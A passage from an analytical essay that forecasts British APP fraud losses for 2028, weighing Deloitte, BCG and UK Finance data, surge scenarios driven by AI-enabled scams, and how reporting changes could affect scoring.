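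Deloitte later published a separate forecast for APP fraud in the United States. Its analysts took 20 of the 48 fraud categories in the Federal Trade Commission's data, estimated how much of each involved victims sending the money themselves, and projected the result under different scenarios. They forecast that losses would grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year. If AI-driven fraud outpaces defences, losses would reach $18.2 billion, growing about 22% a year.

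These rates are low compared with recent growth. Deloitte estimates that losses to investment scams grew more than fourteenfold between 2020 and 2024, and that losses to impostors grew by 27% a year. It therefore assumes a marked slowdown even in the scenario where AI outpaces the defences. In 2025 total fraud losses reported to the Commission rose by about 27%. If APP fraud losses rose as fast, they reached about $10.5 billion, more than in either of Deloitte's scenarios. However, the Commission added 70 data sources that year, so part of the rise may reflect better reporting.

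### BCG and Experian

Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (2026) estimate in BCG's *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?* that AI agents could cut the cost of running scams by 90% or more, and that successful scams and fraud could at least double. Their baseline is the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate that scams cost $442 billion a year worldwide. They show no model linking the fall in costs to the doubling. The doubling is plausible, since a similar fall in costs raised the number of victims 2.4-fold in the worked example based on Herley's model, but that example used invented numbers.

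BCG also gives no date for the doubling. UK Finance's 2026 report includes an estimate from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud detection, that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion in 2025 and that losses had grown by 9.2% a year since 2023. At that rate they would double in about eight years even without AI agents. A doubling would therefore be strong evidence for BCG's view if it happened by 2028, but no evidence if it took until 2034.

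In June 2026, Wesselink and colleagues at BCG expected AI models to be able to run scams lasting days or weeks within one to two years, with freely downloadable models six to twelve months behind the best. Progress on other tasks has been fast. METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Deceiving a person for a week is a different skill, though, and loss figures will lag behind any new ability.

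Gerut (2026), in *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*, reports that the credit-data company Experian expects 2026 to be a "tipping point" for AI-enabled fraud, as criminals' bots mix with the bots that shop for real customers. Experian gave no amount, so loss figures can't show whether the forecast was right.

### A forecast for British APP fraud in 2028

A forecast that can be scored needs a quantity, a date and a source. British APP losses in 2028, as UK Finance first publishes them in 2029, provide all three. These losses come from deception, where AI should matter most, but the figures don't separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't.

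The starting point is the base rate, which is how fast losses usually grow. They rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, or 6.5% a year. Three more years at that rate would give £696 million. But the average hides large swings:

| Year | APP losses | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £583.2m | +39% |
| 2022 | £485.2m | −17% |
| 2023 | £459.7m | −5% |
| 2024 | £484.0m | +5% |
| 2025 | £576.4m | +19% |

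The next step is to bring in the newest data. Business Quarter reports losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. That implies about £259 million for the first half of 2025, and so about £317 million for the second half. Losses were therefore flat from one half-year to the next, and the whole 22% rise had already happened by the end of 2025. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be £632 million. With two more years of ordinary growth, losses in 2028 would be:

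£632m × 1.065² = £717m

AI might make losses grow faster than usual. Earlier surges in British fraud give an idea of how much faster:

| Surge | Losses | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, 2005–2008 | £97m to £170m | 21% |
| Remote card purchases, 2004–2008 | £151m to £328m | 21% |
| Online banking, 2012–2015 | £57m to £134m | 33% |
| All remote banking, 2019–2021 | £151m to £200m | 15% |

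Because APP fraud is already large, the table leaves out the first years of online and mobile banking, when losses multiplied from almost nothing. In a typical surge, losses grew about 21% a year. Earlier defences took at least five years to spread, so it is reasonable to assume that no new defence would end a surge before 2028. Two years of growth at 21% would take losses to £925 million.

Losses could also fall to about £498 million if they declined as they did in 2022 and 2023.

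Someone has to decide how likely each outcome is, and the record doesn't settle this. One reasonable choice is 50% for ordinary growth, 30% for a surge and 20% for a fall. A surge gets more weight than a fall because AI has made conversation cheaper and banks still have no good check on fake sellers and funds. A fall remains possible because British banks now have to refund most victims, and so have more reason to stop scams. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives:

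0.5 × £717m + 0.3 × £925m + 0.2 × £498m ≈ £735m

If the 30% probability of a surge were assigned to ordinary growth instead, the forecast would be about £673 million. The possibility of a surge therefore adds about £62 million, or 9%.

The range around £735 million is wide because yearly growth has typically differed from its average by about 20 percentage points. If those swings are independent, they add up to about 28 points over two years (20 × √2), and an 80% range extends about 1.28 times as far in each direction. On a logarithmic scale, this means dividing and multiplying the estimate by about 1.43, which gives £515 million to £1.05 billion. Five yearly changes are a small sample, and much of the spread comes from the pandemic jump of 2021. If BCG's doubling happened by 2028, losses would be about £1.15 billion, above the top of the range.

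### Varying one assumption at a time

The table shows how the £735 million changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 equals the first | 10% lower: £699m | 23% higher, as in 2025: £820m |
| Ordinary growth is 6.5% a year | −0.3%, the average since 2021: £691m | 12%, the average since 2023: £773m |
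| A surge means 21% a year | 15%: £709m | 33%: £793m |
| The chance of a surge is 30% | 10%: £694m | 50%: £777m |

The amount of fraud British banks record for the second half of 2026 is the largest uncertainty, and it matters more than any single assumption about a surge. UK Finance should publish that figure in 2027. The base rate also depends heavily on the starting year, because losses grew by 6.5% a year from 2020 but didn't grow from 2021.

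The 2002 forecast is also a reason to check the trends within the total. Between 2020 and 2025, losses to redirection scams fell by about 9% a year, while losses to malicious payee scams, such as fake shops and funds, rose by about 17% a year. Extending each trend to 2028 gives £106 million for redirection scams and £698 million for malicious payee scams, or £804 million in all, compared with £696 million from extending the total. The separate forecasts add up to more because malicious payee scams make up a larger share of losses each year. This higher total supports the higher growth rate in the table, although few frauds have kept growing at 17% a year for long.

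### The same question as a loss rate

Losses of £735 million in 2028 would be 28% higher than in 2025, but about 9% lower as a share of payments if payments keep growing at their recent rate. Frontier Economics' figures for Faster Payments imply that the value of payments grew by about 23% between 2023 and the period after the refund rule, or roughly 12% a year. At that rate, payments would be about 40% larger in 2028 than in 2025. In a surge, losses as a share of payments would be about 14% higher than in 2025.

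UK Finance publishes a loss rate every year for card fraud but not for APP fraud, so a forecast of the APP rate would be hard to score. Card fraud cost 5.7p per £100 spent in 2025, down from 6.3p in 2021, a fall of about 2.5% a year. Continuing that trend gives a central estimate of 5.3p in 2028, while the faster decline since 2020 would give 4.8p. In a bad case, the rate would rise as fast as it did between 2011 and 2018 and reach 6.6p. Total unauthorised losses fell by 2% in the first half of 2026, which fits the central estimate better than the bad case.

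A forecaster could therefore expect APP losses to rise and the card loss rate to fall over the same three years.

### Figures that would change the estimate

UK Finance's total for 2026 will be the most useful new number. If it is above about £700 million, the estimate for 2028 should rise to around £820 million. If it is near £600 million, the estimate should drop to about £700 million.

The breakdown by scam type would help show whether AI is involved. If AI is making long conversations cheaper, investment and romance scams should grow fastest. Losses from investment and advance fee scams do not show a surge yet. Investment scams took £126.3 million in the first half of 2026, 29% more than the £97.7 million PYMNTS gives for a year earlier but only 2% more than in the second half of 2025. Advance fee scams more than doubled in number over the year, but their losses fell to £34 million from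 roughly £39 million in the previous half-year.

Open Banking (2026) publishes quarterly fraud data, which come out sooner than UK Finance's. In the first quarter of 2026, the value of fraud fell slightly but was still higher than a year before, and the average loss fell to £676. More frequent but smaller frauds would be consistent with criminals automating their work, but also with banks stopping the larger frauds.

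The number of money mules may be a better guide than the number of scam attempts to how much criminals can steal. In BioCatch's data, reported mule activity rose 16% in 2025, while scam attempts rose 62%. If mule activity started to grow as fast as attempts, criminals would probably be finding enough accounts to move much more money, and a surge in losses would become more likely. A rise in reported mule activity could also mean that banks are getting better at spotting mules.

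The record number of Cifas cases that Muncaster reports is less relevant to this forecast because it came mainly from unauthorised fraud. Headlines are a poor guide too. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links the 2025 rise to AI because two-thirds of cases began online, but scammers were using online adverts long before chatbots. It also puts business losses at £57.6 million, while UK Finance's table gives £75.6 million.

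### How a change of definition could spoil the forecast

Revisions could move the result by more than a year of ordinary growth. TechRound reported APP losses of £450.7 million for 2024, but the 2026 edition gives £484.0 million, 7% more. Finextra's *APP fraud declines in H1; card not present cases up by 26%* gave losses of £213.7 million for the first half of 2024, but the growth rate published a year later implies about £230 million. The forecast therefore specifies the first published figure for 2028. A forecaster should also record the starting figure for 2025, £576.4 million, to separate later revisions from real growth.

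The set of banks that report could also change. If Revolut joined the 35 firms behind the British figures, recorded losses would rise even if no more people were deceived. The fairest score for the forecast would then exclude Revolut's losses, if UK Finance published them separately.

Payments by AI agents could cause a harder problem, because they don't fit clearly into either authorised or unauthorised fraud. If banks classify a deceived agent's payments as unauthorised, APP losses could fall while AI-enabled deception grows. A forecaster could guard against this by also predicting total payment fraud, which was £1.28 billion in 2025. That total would include these payments under either label, provided the agent paid from a bank account or card that UK Finance's members cover.
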